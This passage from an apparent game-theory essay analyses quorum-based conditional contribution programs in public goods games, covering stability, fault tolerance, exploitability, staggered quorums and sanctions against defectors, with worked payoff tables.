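When players share a quorum, their incentives in the linear game resemble those in Palfrey and Rosenthal's all-or-nothing games. Suppose each of the five players either submits a program with a quorum of 3 or never contributes. The table compares the gain from submitting the program with the gains from contributing unconditionally and from contributing to a bridge that takes three units to build and is worth 1.2 to each player.

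| Others who have joined | Linear game, no programs | Linear game, quorum of 3 | Bridge with refunds | Bridge without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |

With a quorum of 3, a player gains by joining if exactly two others have joined, is unaffected if fewer have, and loses money if more have. The same is true of the bridge with refunds, except that an extra contribution to the bridge benefits no one, while an extra contribution in the linear game still produces 0.4 for everyone.

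Palfrey and Rosenthal find that refunds preserve every equilibrium in which no player randomizes, and can add more. The quorum version has some of these extra equilibria. If one player has joined and the other four have not, nobody gains by changing, because the one who joined keeps its unit anyway and a second player joining would still leave the total below 3. Without refunds, a lone contributor to the bridge would lose the unit and so would want to withdraw.

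If players cannot arrange in advance who joins, each may join at random. Nöldeke and Peña study this case for the bridge without refunds. Players there are willing to randomise only if their chance of being pivotal equals the cost of contributing as a share of the benefit. In the linear game with a quorum of 3, a player instead gains 0.2 by joining when pivotal and loses 0.6 by joining when superfluous. The expected gain and loss balance when each player joins with a probability of about 31%, and the players then reach their quorum only about 18% of the time.

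A unanimity quorum removes this difficulty, because a player with a quorum of 5 can never be superfluous. A player who chooses a quorum of 5 over never contributing gains 1 if the other four have also chosen it, and otherwise loses nothing.

### When players or goods differ

Reischmann's theorem also covers players who value the good differently. A contributor with marginal return θᵢ needs at least 1/θᵢ contributors to break even, so each player has its own break-even quorum. If the five players' marginal returns are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is still 0.4, but the break-even quorums are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

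The number of equilibrium outcomes falls from 17 to five. Either nobody contributes, or the first two, three, four or five players do. Three contributors are no longer enough if player 4 is one of them, because player 4 would get only 0.9. Player 5 contributes only if everybody does, and it then gets exactly 1, the same as if nobody contributed. If its marginal return were 0.1 instead of 0.2, it would get 0.5 from full contribution and would refuse. Nobody would then contribute under a unanimity quorum, although the other four could still contribute without one.

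Players may also have different amounts to give. Chen, Tao and Yu (2021), in *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions*, study a project that fails unless contributions reach a total of τ. Player *i* gives either all of its endowment *e*ᵢ or nothing, and receives θᵢ per contributed unit if the project succeeds. A group of contributors is in equilibrium if and only if its total contribution *E* satisfies two conditions for every member:

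τ ≤ *E* < τ + *e*ᵢ and θᵢ*E* ≥ *e*ᵢ

The first condition means that every member is pivotal, since the group reaches the target but would miss it if any one member dropped out. The second means that each member gets back at least what it gave. If every endowment is 1 and τ is a whole number *t*, the conditions reduce to exactly *t* contributors, each with θᵢ*t* ≥ 1. In the linear game, the same conditions apply to programs that count contributed units instead of people.

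Unequal endowments can prevent people from contributing together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the target is 12 units and everyone's marginal return is 0.35. Ten players have 2 units each and five have 5 units each. A player with 2 units is pivotal only if the total contributed is below 14, but a player with 5 units breaks even only if the total is at least 14.3. Six players with 2 units can therefore form an equilibrium, as can three players with 5 units, but no equilibrium includes both kinds of contributor.

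Finding a successful group can also be hard. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The difficulty disappears if every player would break even exactly at the target. In that case, any group that reaches the target but would fall short if any member left is an equilibrium.

The good's value may not be linear in contributions. Suppose the five players have one unit each and can build a bridge that takes four units and is worth 2 to each of them. A fifth unit adds nothing, and an unfinished bridge is worthless.

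| Quorum | Contributors | Payoff to a contributor | Payoff after withdrawing | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no |

The fourth row is an exception to the rule that the number of contributors must equal the quorum, because the bridge itself needs all four contributions. If one of the four players withdraws, the other three still contribute but can't finish the bridge, so the player who withdrew loses a good worth 2 to save one unit. In the linear game the same withdrawal would be profitable, because one missing unit lowers each player's payoff by only 0.4.

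A quorum of 5 is also an equilibrium, but it wastes a unit because one player could keep its unit and get 3 without making anyone else worse off. But in the linear game, the fifth contribution raises everyone else's payoff from 1.6 to 2. Reischmann points out that with nonlinear goods, a group may even gain by cutting its contributions when everyone else responds by contributing nothing.

### Counting contributors or naming them

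A quorum treats all contributors alike. A program could instead name the players whose contributions it requires, as the conditions in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* allow. With five players, there are 16 possible combinations of the others' choices, and a program can contribute or keep in each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. In 168 of them, extra contributions by others never cause the program to stop contributing. Only six of those 168 depend only on how many others contribute, and these are the quorums from 1 to 6.

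Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose that a player should react the same way whenever the others' choices have the same effect on its payoff. In a public goods game, this means reacting only to the others' total contribution and ignoring who contributed what. They also require that when all the others use the same rule, whatever that rule is, a player does at least as well by keeping its own rule as by switching to theirs. If players must also never contribute less when others contribute more, these conditions lead to rules that match the others' average contribution, rounded up or down.

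If players can contribute only 0 or 1, always rounding down means contributing only when all the others do, which is a quorum of 5. Always rounding up means contributing when at least one other player does, which is a quorum of 2. Gudmundsson and Hougaard favour rounding down because players can profitably undercut a group that rounds up. The pivotality condition leads to the same conclusion, because when five programs with a quorum of 2 all contribute, any player can withdraw and get 2.6 while the other four still contribute.

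Programs that name specific players cannot add to the 17 equilibrium outcomes in the example, but they can support them with simpler checks. Suppose player 1 contributes only if player 2 does, player 2 only if player 3 does, and so on, with player 5 depending on player 1. If all five contribute and player 3 withdraws, player 2 stops, then player 1, then player 5, then player 4. Each program checks only one other player, yet everyone is pivotal, and a defector's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Programs that required any one other contributor would have a quorum of 2 and could not make everyone pivotal.

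The chain has to close because if player 5 contributed unconditionally, nobody's contribution would depend on player 1, who could then withdraw and get 2.6. Schelling describes a similar effect among neighbours who can read only if both adjacent houses also have their lamps on. In a circle, everyone keeps their lamp on if everyone else does, but in a line, the people at the ends can't read, so they switch off their lamps, and then their neighbours do the same.

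Conditions that name specific players also prevent substitution. Suppose players 1 to 4 contribute and player 5 offers to take player 1's place. With a quorum of 4, players 2, 3 and 4 would keep contributing because there would still be four contributors. If their programs named player 1, they would stop, even though player 5's unit is worth as much to them. Naming makes more sense when contributions are not interchangeable, for example when a bridge needs a particular landowner's site.

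## Can a group tolerate a few defectors without inviting more?

Under unanimity, a single failure or refusal stops everyone from contributing. With a quorum of 4, the other four could carry on. But threshold programs respond only to whether a player contributes, not why, so if they carry on after an accident, they also carry on after a deliberate defection. A lower quorum is stable only if each player has a good enough chance of being needed to meet it, which depends on how often other programs fail.

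### Stability, safety and immunity

A group might make three different demands of its programs:

- **Stability:** no player gains by switching programs alone.
- **Safety:** a player whose program works never ends with less than 1, the payoff from keeping its unit when nobody else contributes.
- **Immunity:** a fault in one program does not make any other player worse off.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard call a rule safe if a player who follows it gets at least what they could have guaranteed themselves, whatever the others do. A threshold program is therefore safe if its quorum is at or above the break-even level, which is 3 in the five-player example with θ = 0.4.

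This assumes that programs can detect a fault before they contribute. If three programs with a quorum of 3 count one another and one then crashes before contributing, the other two players get 0.8 each. Protecting against one such hidden fault requires a quorum of 4, and protecting against two requires 5.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard also identify the safe rule that produces the highest total payoff, given what the others do. If contributions are 0 or 1, that rule is to contribute whenever the player would at least break even. With five players and θ below 0.25, this requires a quorum of 5. In the example, it requires a quorum of 3, which is safe but not stable if all five players use it.

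*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006), a paper on protocols for sharing secrets, introduced the concept of immunity. A set of strategies is immune to a given number of faults if no group of that size can make anyone outside it worse off, whatever its members do. Faulty players may have broken computers or want something the designer did not expect. The paper's example is Gnutella, a file-sharing network where sharing brought users no obvious benefit. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, but the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

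Threshold programs in the linear game cannot be immune to even one fault if anyone contributes. Suppose a contributor's program fails and keeps its unit. No other program contributes more in response, so total contributions fall by at least one unit, and every other player whose action stays the same loses at least 0.4. A player who also stops contributing might avoid a loss. But if all four other players stop, all five were contributing before, and each of the four sees their payoff fall from 2 to 1.

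The programs are immune if nobody contributes and no quorum is below 3, because a faulty program could only add contributions. So the only immune outcome is the one the players want to avoid. The table shows how the three demands conflict.

| Programs | Stable? | Safe? | Other players' payoffs if one contributor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a quorum of 5 | yes | yes | fall from 2 to 1 |
| Five with a quorum of 4 | no | yes | fall from 2 to 1.6 |
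| Five with a quorum of 2 | no | no | fall from 2 to 1.6 |
| Four with a quorum of 4, one that never contributes | yes | yes | fall from 1.6 to 1, or from 2.6 to 1 for the non-contributor |
| Five that never contribute | yes | yes | – |

A 2011 survey by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, also titled *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, uses a bargaining game to illustrate the difference between stability and immunity. If all the players stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Nobody can gain by leaving, alone or in a group, because 2 is the highest possible payoff. But if even one player irrationally leaves, those who stay get nothing. Unanimity programs are fragile in the same way, although the others lose less when one player defects, because their programs keep their units and they end up with 1.

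The 2006 paper also extends stability to coalitions. It calls a set of strategies resilient against coalitions of a given size if no coalition of that size or smaller can make even one of its members better off. This condition covers coalitions in which one player controls or threatens the others. Five unanimity programs are resilient against coalitions of up to three, but not four. If three members of a coalition of four contribute unconditionally and the fourth keeps its unit, the fourth gets 2.2 and the other three get 1.2 each. Those three lose, so the example is consistent with Gürdal and colleagues' result that no group can make all its members better off by leaving.

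Abraham and colleagues combine these conditions into robustness, which also requires that no coalition can gain by deviating while other players are faulty. Unanimity programs are not robust, because they are not immune, but they still deter defection after some faults. If one or two programs malfunction and always contribute, a defector gets at most 1.8 instead of 2. With four programs and a quorum of 4, a single fault can make defection profitable. If the fifth player's program contributes by mistake, any of the four can defect and get 2.6 instead of 2.

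### Exploitable programs

A player can also enable others to defect by lowering its own quorum. Reischmann calls a player's quorum exploitable if the other players could change theirs so that this player still contributes but is worse off than in the current outcome.

If player 1 lowers its quorum from 4 to 3 in (4, 4, 3, 3, 6), player 2 can profit by defecting, because player 1 would keep contributing even as its payoff fell from 1.6 to 1.2.

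Players 3 and 4 had exploitable quorums from the start, but nobody could profit from them because players 1 and 2 required four contributors. Stricter programs elsewhere in the group can therefore keep an exploitable program from immediately inviting defection.

Whether a quorum is exploitable depends on how many players contribute now:

| Present outcome | Contributor's payoff | Exploitable quorums |
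|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 1 and 2 |
| 3 contribute | 1.2 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 contribute | 1.6 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 5 contribute | 2.0 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The last three rows apply to players who are already contributing. A quorum of 3 is always safe, but a player who uses it becomes exploitable once they have more than 1.2 to lose. If all five contribute, a player must use a quorum of 5 to keep contributing without being exploitable.

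*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the idea to several kinds of contributions, such as cutting emissions and funding research. The definition covers every possible change by the other players, including changes that would hurt them, because players may not know one another's preferences and so can't tell which changes are plausible.

Reischmann and Oechssler describe unexploitable quorums as risk-free strategies, but they are risk-free only in the sense that they protect a player from contributing on worse terms. The player can still lose the public good. If one of four programs with a quorum of 4 fails, the other three players keep their units and so are not exploited, but each one's payoff falls from 1.6 to 1.

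### When programs can fail

Immunity must hold against the worst possible fault, however unlikely. Abraham and colleagues suggest that players could instead assign probabilities to faults and choose the response that does best on average. For threshold programs, this gives an exact condition for tolerance to be stable.

Suppose that all the other players submit programs with a quorum of *t*. Each of these programs independently fails with probability *f*, in which case it keeps its unit. The programs can see which others have failed, but players choose their programs beforehand. A player can then compare running the same threshold program with always keeping its unit:

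| Other programs that work | Payoff from running the program | Payoff from keeping | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *t* − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly *t* − 1 | θ*t* | 1 | θ*t* − 1 |
| *m*, where *m* is at least *t* | θ(*m* + 1) | 1 + θ*m* | −(1 − θ) |

Running the program is at least as good as keeping if

P(exactly *t* − 1 others work) × (θ*t* − 1) ≥ P(*t* or more others work) × (1 − θ)

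The left side is the expected gain from being pivotal, and the right side is the expected loss from contributing when the others would have succeeded without the player. The chance that the player's own program fails does not matter, because a failed program keeps its unit whichever program the player chose.

If nothing ever fails and all the others run the program, *n* − 1 others always work, so the condition requires a quorum of *n*, as the pivotality result does. Unanimity is stable at any fault rate because there are only *n* − 1 other programs, which makes the right side of the condition zero.

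In the example with a quorum of 4, the gain and the cost are both 0.6. The chance that exactly three of the other four programs work is 4(1 − *f*)³*f*, and the chance that all four work is (1 − *f*)⁴. The condition simplifies to 4*f* ≥ 1 − *f*, so a quorum of 4 is stable only if *f* is at least 0.2. The table compares the payoff from defecting with the average payoff to a player whose program works.

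| Fault rate | Everyone uses a quorum of 5 | Everyone uses a quorum of 4 | Defecting when the others use a quorum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| 5% | 1.81 | 1.92 | 2.30 |
| 10% | 1.66 | 1.83 | 2.05 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 30% | 1.24 | 1.49 | 1.38 |

Whenever programs can fail, a quorum of 4 yields a higher payoff than unanimity if everyone sticks to it. At a fault rate of 20%, the payoff is about 1.66, compared with 1.41 under unanimity. But at fault rates below 20%, each player does better by defecting. A quorum of 3 is even harder to sustain. At a 20% fault rate it would yield 1.69, but a defector would get 2.15, and this quorum is stable only if at least 69% of programs fail.

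Players may not bother to defect for a small gain. Abraham and colleagues' survey describes approximate equilibria, in which players can gain a little by defecting, but perhaps not enough to justify writing a new program that might contain bugs. In one of its examples, users of a video-streaming system can gain at most 10% by deviating. By that 10% standard, a quorum of 4 is acceptable at a fault rate of 12%, where defecting raises a player's payoff by about 9%, but not without faults, where defecting raises it by 30%.

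The condition also assumes faults are independent. Suppose all the programs use the same software library, which fails 20% of the time, and every program fails when it does. A player then never finds exactly three other programs working, so a quorum of 4 gives it no reason to contribute. Lowering the quorum wouldn't help anyway, because the programs would never fail one at a time.

A free-form program poses a more serious problem because it could wait to see which others have failed. If the others have a quorum of 4, it could contribute when exactly three of them work and keep its unit when all four do. At a fault rate of 20%, its payoff would be about 1.90 instead of 1.66. It would also do better than the threshold program at every other fault rate between 0 and 100%, so a quorum of 4 is never stable against it.

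Reischmann's mechanism excludes programs that contribute less when others contribute more, because each player can submit only a number. If players could submit free-form programs, the group would have to refuse to count any of this kind. Unanimity needs no such restriction, because no contribution is superfluous when the programs require all five.

### When players defect at random

The same condition applies when players defect on purpose. If each player runs the threshold program with probability *p* and otherwise never contributes, then *f* is 1 − *p*. As before, players will randomize only if both options have the same expected payoff, so the two sides of the condition must be equal. Under unanimity every contributor is needed, so *p* can be 1.

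| Quorum | Probability that each player runs the program | Chance that the group meets the quorum | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 18% | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 74% | 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 100% | 2.00 |

A lower quorum makes success easier for a given number of willing players, but it also reduces the number who are willing. In this example the second effect is larger.

A lenient quorum can achieve only so much when accidents are rare, because players respond to more reliable programs by defecting more. Suppose that the group uses a quorum of 4 and programs fail by accident 10% of the time. Players can gain by defecting, so some will. Cooperating and defecting give equal payoffs when each player contributes to the quorum with an overall probability of 80%, which means that players defect deliberately about 11% of the time. Everyone's average payoff is then 1.66, the same as if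 programs never failed by accident.

Under unanimity, greater reliability raises payoffs. A working program averages more than 1.66 once the fault rate falls below about 10%. If the average also includes players whose own programs fail, the crossover is at about 8%. This group does better with a quorum of 4 above that rate and with unanimity below it, even though unanimity tolerates no defectors.

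*International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) derives the same balance for climate treaties. Countries first decide whether to join, and the treaty then requires its members to cut emissions if doing so benefits them as a group. Each cut is worth 1 to every country and costs *c* to the country that makes it, so *c* corresponds to 1/θ. The treaty therefore requires cuts once its membership reaches the break-even quorum, which is *c* rounded up.

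Several reasons support treating participation as random. If identical countries behave differently, something must determine which ones stay out, and random choice avoids this problem. Hong and Karp also cite Richard Benedick, a US treaty negotiator who objected to academic models that treat the outcome of negotiations as predictable. The game theorist John Harsanyi showed that random choice can represent small private differences in what players want. An observer who can't see those differences can only assign probabilities to what each player will do.

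When *c* is not a whole number, Hong and Karp prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all countries join with the same positive probability. While the break-even quorum stays the same, that probability falls as cuts become more expensive relative to their benefits. But when the quorum rises by one, the probability can jump. In the five-player example, it falls from 52% to 10% as θ drops from 0.49 to 0.35 and the break-even quorum stays at 3. At θ = 0.33, the break-even quorum becomes 4 and the probability rises to 66%, even though the good is worth less, because each member now has more influence over whether the others contribute.

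Countries can't get this effect by setting a stricter quorum for the treaty. Once three have joined, cutting emissions is in their interest, so a threat to do nothing unless five join would not be credible. A program can carry out this threat because its player has committed to the quorum in advance. Hong and Karp mention other models in which countries first agree on a minimum number of members. That agreement can similarly commit members to forgo cuts they would want to make.

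### What happens as groups grow

A unanimity quorum succeeds only if every program works, which has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ for *n* players with fault rate *f*. With a fault rate of 1%, a group of five succeeds 95% of the time, but a group of 100 only 37%. With a fault rate of 5%, the chance of success falls below one half once the group reaches 14 players.

Larger groups can sometimes tolerate more faults without inviting defection, depending on whether the good becomes less valuable to each member as the group grows. The next table shows the lowest quorum that satisfies the condition for two kinds of good, assuming a fault rate of 5%. For the first, θ stays at 0.4, as it might for street lighting. For the second, each unit produces a total of 2 for the group to share, so θ is 2/*n*.

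| Players | Unanimity succeeds | Lowest stable quorum, θ = 0.4 | It succeeds | Lowest stable quorum, θ = 2/*n* | It succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 5 | 77% | 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 9 | 91% | 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% | 18 | 92% | 19 | 74% |
| 50 | 8% | 45 | 96% | 49 | 28% |

When θ stays at 0.4, a group of 50 can tolerate five faults. A player's contribution is unlikely to be decisive, but when it is, the player gains 17 by contributing, because 44 others contribute too. A player whose contribution is not needed still loses only 0.6 by making it. Tolerance therefore becomes easier to sustain as the loss from failure grows.

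With a total return of 2 per unit, a decisive contribution never gains its player more than 1. The condition for tolerating one fault then reduces to *f* ≥ 1/*n*, which means the expected number of faults must be at least one. A group of 50 can tolerate only one fault, and doing so raises its chance of success from 8% to 28%.

*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) finds a similar divide in a model where participation is costly, members have private information, and success requires some fraction of them to take part. As the group grows, the probability of success under the best possible arrangement tends to one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction declines.

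A group's success depends on its size as well as the quorum. If θ stays at 0.4 and the quorum at 3, more potential contributors make success less likely, because each has more reason to leave the task to others. With random participation, the chance of reaching the quorum falls from 18% for five players towards 5% for very large groups. In all-or-nothing games of the bridge type, Palfrey and Rosenthal find that equilibria with random participation disappear as the number of players grows large.

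### Choosing between strict and lenient quorums

There is a strong case for requiring unanimity in a small group with reliable programs. The rule is stable, protects contributors from exploitation, and gives nobody an incentive to wait for others to fill a gap. But it treats every missing contribution as a defection, so one member who has no use for the good can prevent cooperation, however reliable the programs are.

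Small participation costs are another problem. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, study a game in which people decide whether to take part and only the participants then bargain over a public good. They find that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. In Hong and Lim's (2016) experiment with this kind of game, groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than the theory predicts, especially the larger groups.

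Unanimity in the linear game can survive a small cost of submitting a program, but the cost makes players' expectations matter. Suppose the cost is 0.01. In the five-player example, a player should submit a unanimity program only if there is at least a 1% chance that all four others will. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 32% likely to submit one. With θ still at 0.4, the required probability for each player rises to 71% in a group of 20 and 86% in a group of 50. In a large group, players who doubt each other even moderately may therefore all stay out.

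Earlier experiments also give some reason for caution about unanimity. In a review of them, Reischmann notes that a unanimity rule seemed to lower contributions in a 1988 study by Banks and colleagues. But in that kind of experiment, participants vote on a proposed outcome, and one rejection cancels it. People may reject a proposal in the hope of a better one, whereas a player who refuses to meet a quorum of 5 in the linear game only loses the good.

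A group might be able to tolerate accidents without inviting defection if its programs could tell the two apart. Each program could require all five players to submit an approved program, but then contribute as long as at least three of the programs work. A player who openly submitted "never" would stop everyone from contributing and get 1, but a single crash in an approved program would not stop the others. At a fault rate of 20%, a player whose program works would get 1.69 under this rule, compared with 1.41 under plain unanimity.

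The rule would work only if players could not fake a crash. A player who submitted the approved text and then disconnected the machine running it would get 2.15 on average. A central procedure that holds everyone's units in advance, such as a smart contract, would stop players from keeping their units this way. It would also prevent many of the accidents that made a lenient quorum attractive.

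## What can be done to a defector who cannot be excluded?

A deposit can stop players from faking a crash, but nobody can stop a player who openly refuses to contribute from using the good. If the player contributes nothing, the payoff is

payoff = 1 + θ × (total contributed by the others)

The other players can change this payoff only by changing their total contribution, so the only way to punish the defector within the game is to withdraw contributions. It makes no difference to the defector which players withdraw. Each unit withdrawn reduces what the defector receives from the public good by θ, but it reduces what every innocent player receives by the same amount. If the others withdraw everything, the defector is left with a payoff of 1.

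### Why pairwise exchange is easier to police

Suppose the five players instead help one another in pairs. Each starts with 1, and a player who helps one other loses 0.15 and gives that player 0.4. Someone who helps all four others loses 0.6 and gives them 1.6 in total, the same as a contributor in the linear game with θ = 0.4. But here a player can refuse to help one person and still help the rest.

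| Outcome | Defector | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody defects | – | 2.00 |
| One defects and nobody responds (either game) | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Pairwise help: the others refuse only the defector | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Public good: all the others withdraw | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both punishments reduce the defector's payoff to 1. In the pairwise game, refusing to help the defector raises each innocent player's payoff from 1.60 to 1.75, but in the public goods game, punishing the defector lowers each innocent player's payoff from 1.60 to 1.

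### How much withdrawal is enough?

Unanimity programs impose the harshest punishment available, although a much smaller one would deter. Defecting brings no gain if it removes at least 1/θ contributions in total. The defector's own unit is one of these, so the number of other players who withdraw, *s*, must satisfy

*s* ≥ 1/θ − 1

With θ = 0.4, the right side is 1.5, so two other players must withdraw. Group size does not appear in the formula. The next table shows the defector's payoff for different group sizes, with θ fixed at 0.4.

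| Players | If the player contributes | Defects, nobody responds | Defects, two others withdraw | Defects, all others withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 40.6 | 39.8 | 1 |

If a defector in a group of 100 stands to gain 0.6, unanimity programs respond by lowering everyone's payoff by 39. If θ shrinks as the group grows, more players must withdraw their contributions to deter a defector. With θ = 2/*n*, 49 others must do so in a group of 100.

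The players who are supposed to withdraw must themselves have a reason to contribute. Two strict programs are too few, because if one strict player defected, only the other would withdraw. Three are enough, as in Reischmann's profile (5, 5, 5, 1, 1), where a defection by a strict player would make two others withdraw and a defection by a lenient player would make three withdraw.

Reischmann uses this profile to show that full contribution can survive even if only 60% of the players guard against exploitation. The share can be much smaller in larger groups, because three such players are still enough as long as θ stays at 0.4. For example, three players with a quorum of 100 could sustain full contribution alongside 97 players who contribute unconditionally. One of the three would get 39.8 by defecting, and one of the 97 would get 39.4, instead of the 40 each gets by contributing.

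The lenient players in (5, 5, 5, 1, 1) depend on the strict players to act in their own interest. If player 1 defects, players 2 and 3 stop, leaving players 4 and 5 as the only contributors, with 0.8 each. Player 1 loses 0.2, as would each strict player if all three stopped together. But a fault in a strict program would do the same damage to players 4 and 5. They could protect themselves by raising their quorums to 3, since any single defection would then stop everyone, as it does under unanimity.

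### Staggered quorums

In a larger group, a smaller set of players can keep contributing when others defect, without any of them contributing at a loss. Suppose there are ten players and θ is still 0.4. Three players have a quorum of 10, three have a quorum of 7 and four have a quorum of 4. All ten contribute, and each gets 4.

The only deviation that could pay is to keep the unit, which leaves one case to check for each quorum:

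- **Quorum of 10:** If one of these players withdraws, nine remain. The other two with a quorum of 10 stop, which leaves seven contributors, enough for everyone else.
- **Quorum of 7:** If one of these players withdraws, the three with a quorum of 10 stop, which leaves six. The other two with a quorum of 7 then stop, and the four with a quorum of 4 carry on.
- **Quorum of 4:** If one of these players withdraws, the players with quorums of 10 and then 7 stop. Only three remain, so they stop too.

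| Defector's quorum | Players who still contribute | Payoff to the defector | Payoff to others who stop | Payoff to those who still contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |

Every defector gets less than 4, so this is an equilibrium. It works because each step down removes at least three contributors, enough to cancel the gain from defecting. If the first step led to eight contributors instead of seven, a defector would get 4.2. The last group must also have at least three members, or its members would do better if they stopped contributing. The smallest group that can meet both requirements at θ = 0.4 has six players, with quorums of (6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3).

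A single fault leaves seven, four or no contributors, depending on whose program fails, whereas under unanimity it always leaves none. If each of the ten programs is equally likely to fail, the group's average payoff after a fault is 1.99, compared with 1 under unanimity.

The loss falls mainly on the players who keep contributing. When a player with a quorum of 10 defects, that player and the two others who withdraw each get 3.8, a loss of 0.2. The seven who keep contributing each get 2.8, a loss of 1.2, which is six times the defector's loss.

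This gives players a reason to want the strictest quorum for themselves. Suppose exactly one of the other nine programs fails, with equal probability for each. A player with a quorum of 10 then gets 2.16 on average, compared with 1.96 for a quorum of 7 and 1.80 for a quorum of 4. However, a player cannot gain by raising its quorum alone. If a player with a quorum of 4 raised it to 10, the remaining players could no longer support either fallback, so any single fault would leave no contributors and that player's average would fall from 1.80 to 1. The arrangement can therefore last once it exists, but the players must first agree on who takes the lower quorums.

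### What targeted punishment requires

To punish only the defector, the other players need an action that harms no one else, and they need to know who defected. Cooper and colleagues construct a three-player game that shows why both matter. Players 2 and 3 can either cooperate, which gives 3 to each player, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing, take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, or do the reverse.

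If nobody defects, each player gets 6. The table shows what can happen after player 2 defects.

| Response | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 takes 3 from player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 defects too | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 3 defects, and player 1 takes 3 from player 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Player 3 defects, and player 1 takes 3 from player 3 | 0 | 11 | 5 |

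Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and either response alone takes away only 3. The threat deters player 2 only if player 3 withdraws and player 1 also redirects money away from player 2, which together take away 6. Player 1, who never defected, still ends with nothing because players 2 and 3 have both stopped producing benefits for the group.

The last two rows differ only in whom player 1 punishes. In both, player 2 defects to get more and player 3 defects in response. If player 1 mistakes player 3 for the first defector and punishes it, player 2 gets 11 and loses nothing by having defected first. Player 1 therefore has to know who defected first.

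Cooper and colleagues solve this with simulation programs that look back over several rounds, so player 1's program can identify the first defector. Cooperation is an equilibrium if ε, the chance that a program acts without simulating the others, is below one sixth. In their three-player prisoner's dilemma, programs don't need to identify the first defector, because withdrawal punishes everyone regardless of who it was.

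Threshold programs in the linear game lack both things that player 1 needs. They count contributors but don't record who stopped first, and even a program that kept such a record would have no action that affected only the first defector.

### Adding a sanction or an excludable benefit

A group can add such an action from outside the public goods game. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) proposes that players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives up part of their own payoff. In the five-player example, defecting always gains 0.6, so a penalty slightly above 0.6 makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do. A defector can pay the penalty out of the unit they kept, and nobody pays it if everyone contributes.

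The penalty also means that the other players need not withdraw after a fault. If one program fails, the other four still contribute and get 1.6 each, instead of the 1 they would get under unanimity.

The contract needs an outside body that can collect the penalty or make sure the defector destroys it. Fligler argues against paying the penalty to other players, because the recipient may share it with the defector, which can't happen if the money is destroyed. In one of the paper's three-player examples, a player who defects pays 10 to a second player, who can return enough of it to leave both better off than if everyone had cooperated.

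Players may also refuse to sign. If the contract binds only those who sign it, signing amounts to contributing, and someone who stays out while the other four sign gets 2.6 instead of 2. Fligler solves this by having the contract take effect only if everyone signs. With this unanimity quorum for signatures, one person can still prevent cooperation by refusing to sign, but a program that fails later can't prevent it.

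Fligler's main result for public goods also applies when outside constraints remove some of the players' options. The result assumes that any two players would gain by contributing together, which requires θ to be above one half. The example with θ = 0.4 does not meet this assumption, but the penalty of just over 0.6 still works there when all five players are free to choose.

The group can also link the public good to something it can withhold. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members cannot deny any country a healthier ozone layer, but they can restrict trade with countries that stay out. Barrett notes that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases contained no comparable measure. In the five-player example, a membership benefit would have to be worth at least 0.6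 to deter a defector while the other four kept contributing.

Such measures are worthwhile only if they cost less than the withdrawals they prevent. Suppose that maintaining a sanction costs each player 0.05. When everyone contributes, each gets 1.95 instead of 2. If one other player's program fails, a player whose program works gets 1.55 instead of the 1 it would get under unanimity. If at most one of the others can fail, the sanction raises that player's expected payoff when the chance of a failure is above about 8%.

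If there is no outside body, the contributors have to impose the sanction themselves. Suppose a player can give up 0.05 to lower a defector's payoff by 0.15. Four contributors could then cancel the defector's gain of 0.6 by giving up 0.2 in total. But each would rather leave the punishing to the other three, so punishment becomes a second public good. Withdrawal has the opposite problem, because a player who withdraws gains 0.6 if nobody else reacts, while the rest of the group bears the loss.

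Programs could also make sanctions conditional, for example by paying for a sanction only if enough others do. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, study punishment that group members carry out together. *Rethinking climate agreements* models treaty negotiations in which each country chooses when to join and, separately, whether to penalise countries that do not.

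### Would the others carry out their threat?

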